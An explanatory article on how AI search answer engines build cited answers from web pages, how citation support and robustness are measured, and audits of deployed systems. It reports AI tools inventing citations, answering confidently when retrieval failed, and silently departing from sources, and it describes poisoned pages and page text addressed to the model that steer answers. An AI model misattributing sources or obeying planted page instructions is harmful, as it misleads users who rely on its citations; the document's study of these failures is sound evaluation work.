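# Keeping AI search answers faithful to their sources and robust to misleading pages

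## How a search system writes an answer from web pages

An answer engine is a search system that retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. The best-known example is Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the ordinary search results. ChatGPT search and Perplexity work similarly. An ordinary search engine ranks pages for the user to read, while an answer engine also condenses them. Its answer can mislead the user either by departing from the pages or by following them closely when they are wrong.

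Many people now get answers this way. In a May keynote, Google's chief executive said that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, Google's version for longer and more exploratory questions, had passed 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). By July, Google had combined the two into one search experience, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Google search queries have since shown their strongest year-on-year growth in five years, and that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones.

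"Monthly users" is a loose measure here, because people get AI Overviews without asking for them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026, and an overview appeared on 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Trending queries are weighted towards the day's news, so the overall share may well differ for everyday searches, but the gap between questions and other queries is so wide that it probably exists there too. Many users also read the answer without clicking through to a result. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

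### Retrieval-augmented generation

AI search answers are based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique named by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This "parametric memory" is hard to inspect and update. Lewis and colleagues added a second memory made of plain text, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turned each passage and each question into a vector (a list of numbers), then selected the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector. These passages went to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, which wrote the answer. In training, the model used 5 or 10 passages per question.

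In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator writes $y$ with that passage in front of it. So the answer is a weighted vote among passages. Training pushes the retriever towards passages that help to produce right answers, but once a question comes in, nothing in the formula checks whether a passage is true.

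Current answer engines use the same idea, mostly without the formula. They put extracts from many pages into one long text and rely on the model to combine them.

### From the question to the cited answer

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) describe a general model of an answer engine in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. Companies publish little about the internals of their commercial systems, which surely differ in detail, so the model is best treated as an outline. Suppose someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds.

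The engine first turns the question into several searches, sometimes using personal information about the user. Google calls this query fan-out. Its guide for website owners uses the lawn question as an example, with queries such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said the sub-queries run in parallel and each returns its own results, Search Engine Journal reported. Outside publishers cannot edit these queries, but they can guess them and publish a page for each one. Google's guide treats this as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or generated answers. Deep research systems, which run many searches and write a long cited report, are more vulnerable to manipulation at this step because text on an early page can steer later queries.

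Each query then goes to a search engine, which returns its top-ranked pages. Publishers have a lot of influence here, since the usual work of getting a page to rank well still counts. To appear in Google's generated answers, a page must be in Google's index and qualify to appear with a snippet, and its site must be included in the generative features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. An earlier Google guidance page, *AI features and your website*, listed only the first two conditions. Publishers can also hold text back with a "noindex" tag, which keeps a page out of search, or with "nosnippet" and "max-snippet", which limit how much of the page Google shows.

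Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first-page results for the same query. They infer that AI Overviews select sources through a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking. Fan-out alone could produce much the same pattern, since the sub-queries have their own results. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart without access to the system.

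In Mochizuki and Noguchi's model, the engine next extracts and summarizes the content of each page, so the language model that writes the answer may never receive the original wording. A qualification such as "only on established grass" can disappear in this step. The publisher controls all the text being summarized, which on some pages includes instructions addressed to the language model instead of to human visitors.

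The engine then assembles the context, which is the text the model receives as input. It contains the question, the extracts and usually some instructions from the company that runs the engine. Publishers don't control how the context is laid out, but their text is part of the same input as the question and the company's instructions.

The model uses the context to generate the answer, one word or part of a word at a time. It draws on both the extracts and its parametric memory, and the finished text doesn't show which of them a given sentence came from. Publishers can influence this step through the wording of their pages, because some phrasings are more likely than others to appear in answers.

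Finally, the system gives each sentence of the answer a set of citations, which can be empty. A citation presents a page as evidence for a statement, but does not necessarily show where the statement came from. According to Google's earlier guidance, its models find more supporting pages while generating a response, so that Google can display a wider set of links. This leaves unclear whether the models used a linked page to write the answer or only found it in time to display it with the answer.

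Mochizuki and Noguchi write that an outside page can change an answer only if a search returns it among the top results and the model then uses its content. They are discussing malicious pages, but the same conditions apply to honest ones. Even a persuasive page has no effect if it ranks fortieth or if the model ignores it.

Much of the research on RAG concerns systems without this exposure. They search a closed collection that their developers chose, such as a company's manuals or, in the original experiments, a frozen copy of Wikipedia. An attacker must first get a document into that collection. On the open web, anyone can publish and pages change all the time, so Mochizuki and Noguchi assume that malicious content is always present in what an answer engine searches. Findings from closed collections therefore apply only in part to the open web. A model should follow the text in its context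 about as readily in both settings, but how often bad text gets there will differ.

### Faithful answers and true answers

Google's *AI Overviews*, a company blog post from May 2024, says that the feature combines a customized language model with Google's core ranking systems, and that Google built it to "only show information that is backed up by top web results". The post says that, as a result, AI Overviews generally don't make things up as other language model products might. It says the usual causes of errors are a misread query, a misread nuance of language on a page, or a shortage of good pages. It also says AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that show a passage from a single page, but gives no figures.

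Google published the post because people had just begun mocking AI Overviews. Someone had asked how many rocks to eat. Hardly anyone had written seriously about that question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to it. Another overview passed on a forum suggestion to use glue to get cheese to stick to pizza. Web results backed up both answers, so neither case contradicts the claim that they do.

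These cases show the difference between faithfulness and factual accuracy. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved pages, whether or not they are true, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world, whatever the pages contain. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on training models to stay with their input, makes the same distinction between faithfulness and factuality. The lawn question has no single right answer, so this table uses a question from one of the test sets that Lewis and colleagues used: what currency does a visitor need in Scotland? The correct answer is pounds sterling, and the pages in the table are invented.

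| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the page** | The page gives the currency as pounds. The answer is "pounds". | The page gives the currency as euros. The answer is "euros". |
| **Unfaithful to the page** | The page describes Edinburgh Castle and never mentions money. The answer is "pounds", with a link to the page. | The page gives the currency as pounds. The answer is "euros". |

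The answers about rocks and glue were faithful to their sources but false. Deployed systems also give answers that are both unfaithful and false, though Google's post might suggest otherwise. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* described overviews that made up definitions and linked to pages that did not support them.

Unfaithful but true answers are the hardest to notice, because nothing in the answer is wrong. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' early system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from the passages, which would have scored zero. Some of those answers may have relied on clues in the passages, so the figure may overstate how many were unfaithful. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It pairs each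 question with two nearly identical contexts, one of which lacks the key information. The model must answer from the complete context and abstain on the other, for instance by saying "I don't know". A correct answer from the incomplete context counts against the model, because it probably drew on its own memory.

A correct answer should still be marked down if the linked page doesn't support it, because a reader who clicks through from "pounds" to a page about a castle can't check the answer. If the model answers from memory in the same way when its memory is out of date, the answer will be false but the link will look just as credible. An answer may also agree with one retrieved page but link to another, so measures of support score citations separately from the text.

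### The cost of following the pages

The original RAG experiments showed that changing a system's source text can change its answers. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy. With the copy that matched the year in question, the system named the right person about 70% of the time. With the wrong copy, it was right for 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues presented this as a benefit, since whoever maintains the text can update the answers without retraining the system. It is also the central difficulty for AI search, because anyone can publish text on the open web.

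A model that follows its source pages more closely also follows misleading pages more closely. Faithfulness tests don't detect this problem. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) points out that a system that answers faithfully from a poisoned document scores well on current metrics, because they compare the answer with the retrieved text without checking whether that text is accurate.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions, giving them one document at a time and measuring how often their answers agreed with the established one. On one question set, helpful documents brought commercial models close to full agreement. Harmful documents lowered agreement below its level with no document at all, and documents written to deceive often lowered it drastically. Even the weaker deceptive documents, which reworded existing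 text, left openly available models at around 55–70% agreement in many cases. Texts written from scratch to argue for a wrong answer did the most damage. A real search engine would usually supply other pages as well, so these results are better evidence of how far a document can shift a model's answers than of how often this happens.

Methods that make a model adhere more closely to its context can increase other errors, even when the pages are accurate. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) compared several such methods. One of them, COIECD, reduced the unfaithful answers it targets by 8.6% on average, while errors from misreading the context rose by as much as 12.8%.

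Better models can, to some extent, recognize a bad page and set it aside, but this causes a different problem. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on documents that assert false or harmful claims, and found that faithfulness fell as model quality rose. The paper traces the effect to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves towards users. The models departed from the source without saying so. This seems to conflict with the health results, where models followed bad documents too readily. Perhaps models override claims they recognize as false and accept ones that are fluent and unfamiliar, but neither paper settles this. When a model silently corrects a source, the user of an answer engine sees a true sentence with a link to a page that contradicts it, and no hint that the two disagree. An answer that reported the page's claim and added that it is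 wrong would be both faithful and accurate.

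## How support and robustness are measured

### The attribution standard

To count unsupported sentences, researchers need a rule for when a page supports a sentence. The usual rule, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement $s$ is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". The reader interprets $s$ relative to a stated time, because the truth of a phrase like "died over 15 years ago" depends on the year.

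In one example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never mentions an age. In a harder example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to add the numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions, so sensible people could disagree about whether the source supports it.

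Many sentences in an answer are unclear without context. For example, "He was 25 years old" needs a name and a date, so annotators first work out what the sentence means in context and then check that fuller version against the source. By design, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) doesn't measure whether the source is right, so the overview about eating rocks would pass because its source supports it.

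### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied this standard to four answer engines in 2023. They split each answer into sentences and asked annotators which ones needed a source. Nearly all did, because Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions were remarks by the system about itself and questions to the user. Citation recall is then

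$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations together fully support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

and citation precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that support only part of their statement, on two conditions: all the statement's citations together must support the whole of it, and none may do so alone. Without this term, an engine would lose marks for combining two pages that each supply half of a sentence.

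Here is an invented answer to the earlier question about a lawn full of weeds.

| Statement | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds spread fastest in thin grass. | None | No |
| Vinegar kills weeds and spares the grass. | Page A, which warns that vinegar kills grass | No |
| Long grass shades out weed seedlings. | Page B, which agrees | Yes |
| Pull dandelions after rain, then reseed the gap. | Page C, on pulling; page D, on reseeding | Yes, by C and D together |
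| Spray herbicide in dry weather. | Page E, which agrees; page F, on lawnmowers | Yes, by E |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count (B, C, D and E), so precision is 4/6, or 67%. The statement about thin grass lowers recall even if it is true. Deleting the link to page A would raise precision to 4/5 and leave recall unchanged. Citing the whole web after every sentence would probably raise recall but reduce precision to nearly zero. To discourage both tricks, Liu and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 63% here.

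Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated these measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if not. Write this as $\phi(\text{text}, s)$. A statement $s$ with citations $C$ has a recall of 1 if $\phi(C, s) = 1$, with all the cited passages joined together. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

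$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1,$$

that is, if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it. A citation counts towards precision if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

For the lawn answer, this gives the same 3/5 and 4/6. The two definitions give different results if the sentence about dandelions gets a third link, to a page G that also covers only reseeding. Liu and colleagues' rule would credit C, D and G. ALCE would credit only C, because D and G each make the other unnecessary and so both count as irrelevant. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar problem with citations in the middle of a sentence. If one linked page supports the whole sentence and another supports only the clause before its link, ALCE treats the second link as redundant, though it is reasonable. Scoring each atomic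 claim (a single checkable assertion) separately avoids this.

Neither measure assesses whether the answer is good. Gao and colleagues tried a system that returned the top search result word for word and cited it, and its citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE detects this problem only because it also scores fluency and correctness.

### The automated procedure

Liu and colleagues used 34 annotators to evaluate four engines. Larger audits use models for most of this work. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues had a language model split each overview into atomic claims and replace pronouns with names, so each claim made sense alone. Their software then downloaded the cited pages and removed menus and footers. The language model compared each claim with the text and assigned one of five labels: clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. The researchers then added up the labels,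 counting "clear" and "vague" as supported.

Each step can go wrong. Two annotators checked how the model split 100 overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model missed 273 facts. Those facts never reach the verifier (the model that judges support), so they aren't counted in the result. Leaving them out barely changes the result if they are supported about as often as the rest, but the check doesn't show whether they are.

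The labels also depend on judgment. One "vague" claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. Xu and colleagues' scheme counts the claim as supported, but a strict reader applying the test "According to $P$, $s$" might well reject it.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited AI Overviews on health questions. They followed Google's own grouping, treating each paragraph or bullet point and its links as one statement. Their verifier, HallOumi, could not process a long page at once, so they split pages into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words). A sentence passed if HallOumi gave at least a 50% probability that it was supported by at least one window from a page cited for that statement. The statement passed if at least half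 of its factual sentences did.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, checked every claim against all the pages cited anywhere in the overview. A claim with the wrong link passes their test if the right page is cited elsewhere in the overview, but it fails Agnoli and colleagues' test. A bullet point with one supported sentence and one invented sentence passes Agnoli and colleagues' test, while Xu and colleagues would mark the invented sentence separately. Comparing percentages from the two audits directly therefore makes little sense.

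### How well verifiers agree with people

Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two judges who both say "supported" most of the time will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Agnoli and colleagues had people check 100 statements. The people found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54, and they agreed on 81. By chance they would have agreed on $0.67 \times 0.54 + 0.33 \times 0.46 = 0.51$ of them. Kappa is therefore $(0.81 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51)$, or about 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

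Verifiers come in roughly three kinds: general entailment models, such as the one in ALCE; models trained specifically to check generated text against sources, such as HallOumi; and general language models prompted to act as judges. Three papers from 2026 test the last kind. *Verified Misguidance* checked the judge behind its CiteTrace ratings, which include a five-level fidelity scale, on 200 samples for each of five tasks. *LegalCiteTrust* compared a judge with a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports. *GANDR* compared its claim checker with two law-trained annotators.

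| Test | Verifier | Agreement with people ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model | 0.70 for recall, 0.53 for precision |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi | 0.61 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | Language-model judge | 0.82 |
| *GANDR* | Language-model judge | 0.28 |

In *GANDR*, the checker's agreement with the annotators was only 0.28, but the two annotators reached 0.85 with each other, so the task was clear enough to label consistently. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked proper support but disagreed about which of four labels applied. That makes the 0.28 less of a concern when the checker is used only to count unsupported claims.

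High agreement can also come from easy test cases. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) planted errors in real legal citations and tested whether fourteen model configurations could catch them. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the citation named the wrong case, but when it named the right case and the wrong page, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page if it was on the right topic. Prompting them to check the cited page caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Web citations rarely specify a page number, but models that check them probably have the same weakness, because the pages an answer engine cites are nearly always on the right topic.

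Using a more expensive model as the judge doesn't clearly help. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, and their confidence intervals on factual support all overlapped. However, the reference labels came from a council of six language models, so the test measures agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) objects to such juries because averaging several unreliable thresholds doesn't tie the result to the truth. The paper instead ties its measure to reference labels and bounds the remaining error.

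### Groundedness benchmarks

Groundedness benchmarks give a model a text instead of having it search, and test only whether its response is faithful to that text. In Google's FACTS Grounding, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law, each with an instruction to use only the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) uses judge models that first disqualify responses that don't fulfil the request, so that a model can't score well with a safe, empty reply. The judges then check whether the document supports the entire response. The score combines the verdicts of several judges to reduce bias.

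*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same prompts for the second version and updated the judges. In its December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. On the suite's separate search test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9%, so finding the right answer and staying faithful to a document are at least partly different skills.

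One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so a score of 74% does not mean that 26% of claims lacked support. Long responses have more chances to fail because they contain more claims. If a response contains ten claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the whole response passes with probability $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%.

### Correcting for a verifier's errors

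HallOumi classified 47.1% of the cited statements in the health audit as supported. It was stricter than the people who checked its results. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they considered the statement supported and HallOumi did not. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

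Suppose the true share of supported statements is $p$. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of truly supported statements that the verifier accepts, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. The verifier will then accept a share

$$\text{observed} = p \cdot Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

In the sample of 100, HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people found supported (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they found unsupported (90.9%). The corrected estimate is therefore

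$$p = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} = 0.567.$$

Support rises from 47.1% to 56.7%, but the 95% interval also widens, from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%. The narrow interval included only the sampling error from 12,175 statements. The wide one also includes uncertainty about HallOumi's error rates, which were estimated from 100 hand-checked statements. Changing three of HallOumi's judgments on those statements moves the estimate by five to seven points. It would be 62% if HallOumi had rejected all 33 unsupported statements instead of 30, and 50% if it had rejected 27. Checking a few hundred more statements by hand would therefore help much more than checking another thousand overviews, which would barely narrow the interval.

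The correction assumes that the human judgments are correct and that HallOumi makes errors at the same rate on the full set as in the sample. One person judged 60 of the audited statements and another judged the other 40, with no overlap, so their rate of disagreement can't be measured.

Errors on individual claims don't always change the total, because they cancel out when a judge wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects. *LLMpedia* (2026), which used a language-model judge to check generated encyclopedia articles, found that the judge's disagreements with people largely cancelled out. The health audit had 3 errors of one kind and 16 of the other, so most of them did not cancel out.

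The choice of denominator affects the result about as much as the correction does. The 56.7% covers only statements with citations that Agnoli and colleagues could score. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, and each counts as a failure under Liu and colleagues' definition of recall. Including them would lower the corrected figure to about 40%.

### Pages that auditors cannot read or that have changed

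A verifier needs the text of the cited page, and many sites block automated visitors. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six ways of fetching each page, ending with an archived copy from the Wayback Machine, but still couldn't retrieve 11.7% of the pages that overviews cited. If the readable pages didn't support a statement and at least one page was missing, they set the statement aside as indeterminate. This is fairer than calling it unsupported, but it still biases the result, because a statement with a missing page counts only if another page supports it. If the missing pages supported none of the 2,618 indeterminate statements, HallOumi's raw support rate would fall from 47.1% to 39%, and if they supported all of them, it would rise to 56%.

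Xu and colleagues excluded social media and video sites, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five sites that overviews cited most. For 262 pages with paywalls, they used only the visible part. A claim can therefore be labeled "omitted" when its evidence is in a video or behind a paywall. They describe omitted claims only as ones that the text they could retrieve does not address.

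Cited pages can also change after an answer appears. By the time an auditor visits a live news page a week later, the publisher may have removed the sentence that supported a claim, or added one that wasn't there before. The engine may also have used an older copy from its index. A check that the link works, such as the one in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, shows only that the server returned a page. The best an outsider can do is save every cited page when saving the answer. An archived copy from a different date is a weaker substitute.

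### Support and actual use

Suppose an engine answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model surely had the answer in its parameters already and may have picked the page afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where a citation is faithful only if the page supports the statement and also helped to cause it. Because faithfulness can also mean just that an answer agrees with its pages, "use" is the clearer word here. A reader who only wants to check a fact may not care whether the answer or the page came first, but the order matters once the model's memory is out of date.

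Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, and appended them to other documents that offered no evidence for the statement. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was on the right topic but had previously been left uncited. This is good evidence that the model places citations partly by matching words. Because the test counted only planted phrases, it doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations point to documents the model didn't use. It also doesn't show where the answer itself came from.

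Removing a passage is a more direct test. *ProvenAI* (2026) defines a source's influence by whether taking it out of the context changes the answer or its citations. With access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can measure the change without generating a new answer:

$$\Delta_j = \log p(s \mid q, C) - \log p(s \mid q, C \setminus \{d_j\})$$

where $q$ is the question, $C$ the retrieved passages and $d_j$ the passage removed. A large drop suggests that the statement depended on that passage. A small drop is ambiguous, because another passage may contain the same fact or the model may have it in memory. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* deals with the first possibility in its paired contexts. It replaces a key passage with an irrelevant one, and two postgraduate students keep the example only if the remaining text lacks enough evidence for an answer.

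In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, typically a year, with a false one wherever it appeared in the passages. They classified a claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it still gave the original. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

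The rates depend a good deal on the setup. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the year was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years, presumably because an absurd date is easier to override. An earlier round left the true year in the passages' titles, so a model could read it there and seem to be using memory. Fixing this roughly halved the rates. The two largest models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, were far smaller than those behind commercial engines.

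With these labels, Abbas and colleagues could test how well removing context identifies claims that came from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's probabilities at the exact position of the number, with and without the whole context, averaged 0.79, but even this comparison partly measured what the model could recall rather than what it had used.

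Entailment models scored about 0.5, missing that the cited text contradicted the claim. This looks more like the weakness Verma found, where a passage on the right topic was enough to pass as support, than the problem Abbas and colleagues describe. They say the result is inevitable because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That is a sound argument for unedited pages, where a check of support can't show whether the model used a page that supports its claim. It can't explain this result, because the edits had removed the original number from every passage.

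Outsiders mostly can't run these tests on a commercial engine because they can't edit its context. In deep research systems, the model that writes the report may have seen only another agent's notes on the pages, so *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors to individual agents.

### Measuring robustness

Tests of support can't detect tampering, so researchers run the same query with and without manipulated content and compare the answers. The basic measure is the attack success rate:

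$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{test cases that produce the outcome the attacker wanted}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

Suppose a company publishes a page to get its weedkiller recommended. In 200 test questions with the page present, 60 answers recommend the product, so the attack success rate is 30%. If 20 answers (10%) recommend it without the page, the increase is only 20 percentage points. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so the test needs several runs both with and without the page. The fairest comparison replaces the company's page with a harmless one in the same place, because adding any page can push another out of the context.

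Attack success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. An answer that only mentions the weedkiller counts as a successful attack under a loose definition, but not under one that requires a recommendation. The rates also depend on where the experiment starts. Many experiments put the manipulated page directly into the context, which skips the problem of getting it retrieved. If a search returns the page for 5% of queries and the model follows it 60% of the time once it is there, the attack succeeds on 3% of queries. Both 60% and 3% are legitimate attack success rates, but the first covers only queries where the page was retrieved, while the second covers all queries.

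An attack can damage an answer without reaching its goal. Retention of good evidence is the share of sound pages, or correct claims, in the original answer that remain after the manipulation. If an answer drew on eight good pages before and six of them afterwards, retention is 75%, even if the weedkiller never appears. The measure also applies to defences, which may remove good pages along with bad ones.

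The false rejection rate is the share of honest pages that a defence discards or, for a system that can abstain, the share of answerable questions it declines. A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of 0% but a false rejection rate of 100%.

Even a low false-rejection rate can do a lot of harm when manipulated pages are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 is manipulated, and a filter catches 95% of manipulated pages but wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. It will discard about 50 honest pages for each manipulated one. Abbas and colleagues give a break-even rule for flagging claims from memory that also applies here. If missing a bad item does $c$ times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are right exceeds $1/(1+c)$. At most 45% of their own detector's flags were right, which is too few to be worthwhile if both errors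 do equal harm. Only about 2% of the pages the filter rejects are manipulated, so using it is worthwhile only if letting in a manipulated page does more than 50 times the harm of losing an honest one.

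## How often deployed systems make unsupported claims

### Audits from 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, about half the sentences that commercial answer engines wrote lacked full support from the pages they cited. Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to new questions on Reddit and essay topics such as whether wealth should be inheritable. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet and linked to a NASA page. According to the page, researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, a difference that someone asking what the telescope has discovered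 would probably miss.

Annotators tended to find answers more fluent and useful when the citations were worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this, because engines that stuck closely to the wording of their source pages got good citation scores but included some sentences that didn't fit the question. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the other three engines declined fewer than 0.5%. All four have since changed their models or closed, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

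In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called SourceCheckup to check seven language models' answers to 800 medical questions against the sources they cited. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the responses weren't fully supported by those sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

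Journalists have tested the more basic skill of finding the right article. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight search tools by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

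The tools rarely indicated that they hadn't found the article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mostly because they declined less often. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

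These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, so a tool might have had no way to read the article and should then have declined to answer. The test is better evidence of what the tools do when retrieval fails, and most of them made something up. Formal access didn't reliably help. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a content partnership with OpenAI.

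Columbia Journalism Review asked all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy, and Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. Google, whose Gemini had given only one completely correct answer, didn't reply.

A larger test of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31% and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Broadcasters have a stake in the result because these answers compete with their websites. The percentages are shares of whole answers,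 not individual claims.

### From user complaints to automatic measures

In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 specialists use answer engines on questions from their own fields, where they could recognize a bad answer. Most were doctoral students, researchers or industry experts. In 90-minute sessions, each alternated between Google and one of three engines (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat) and commented aloud. All 21 complained of citations that didn't support the statements they were attached to, and 18 complained of missing citations. One participant recognized a statement as true but couldn't find it in the cited source.

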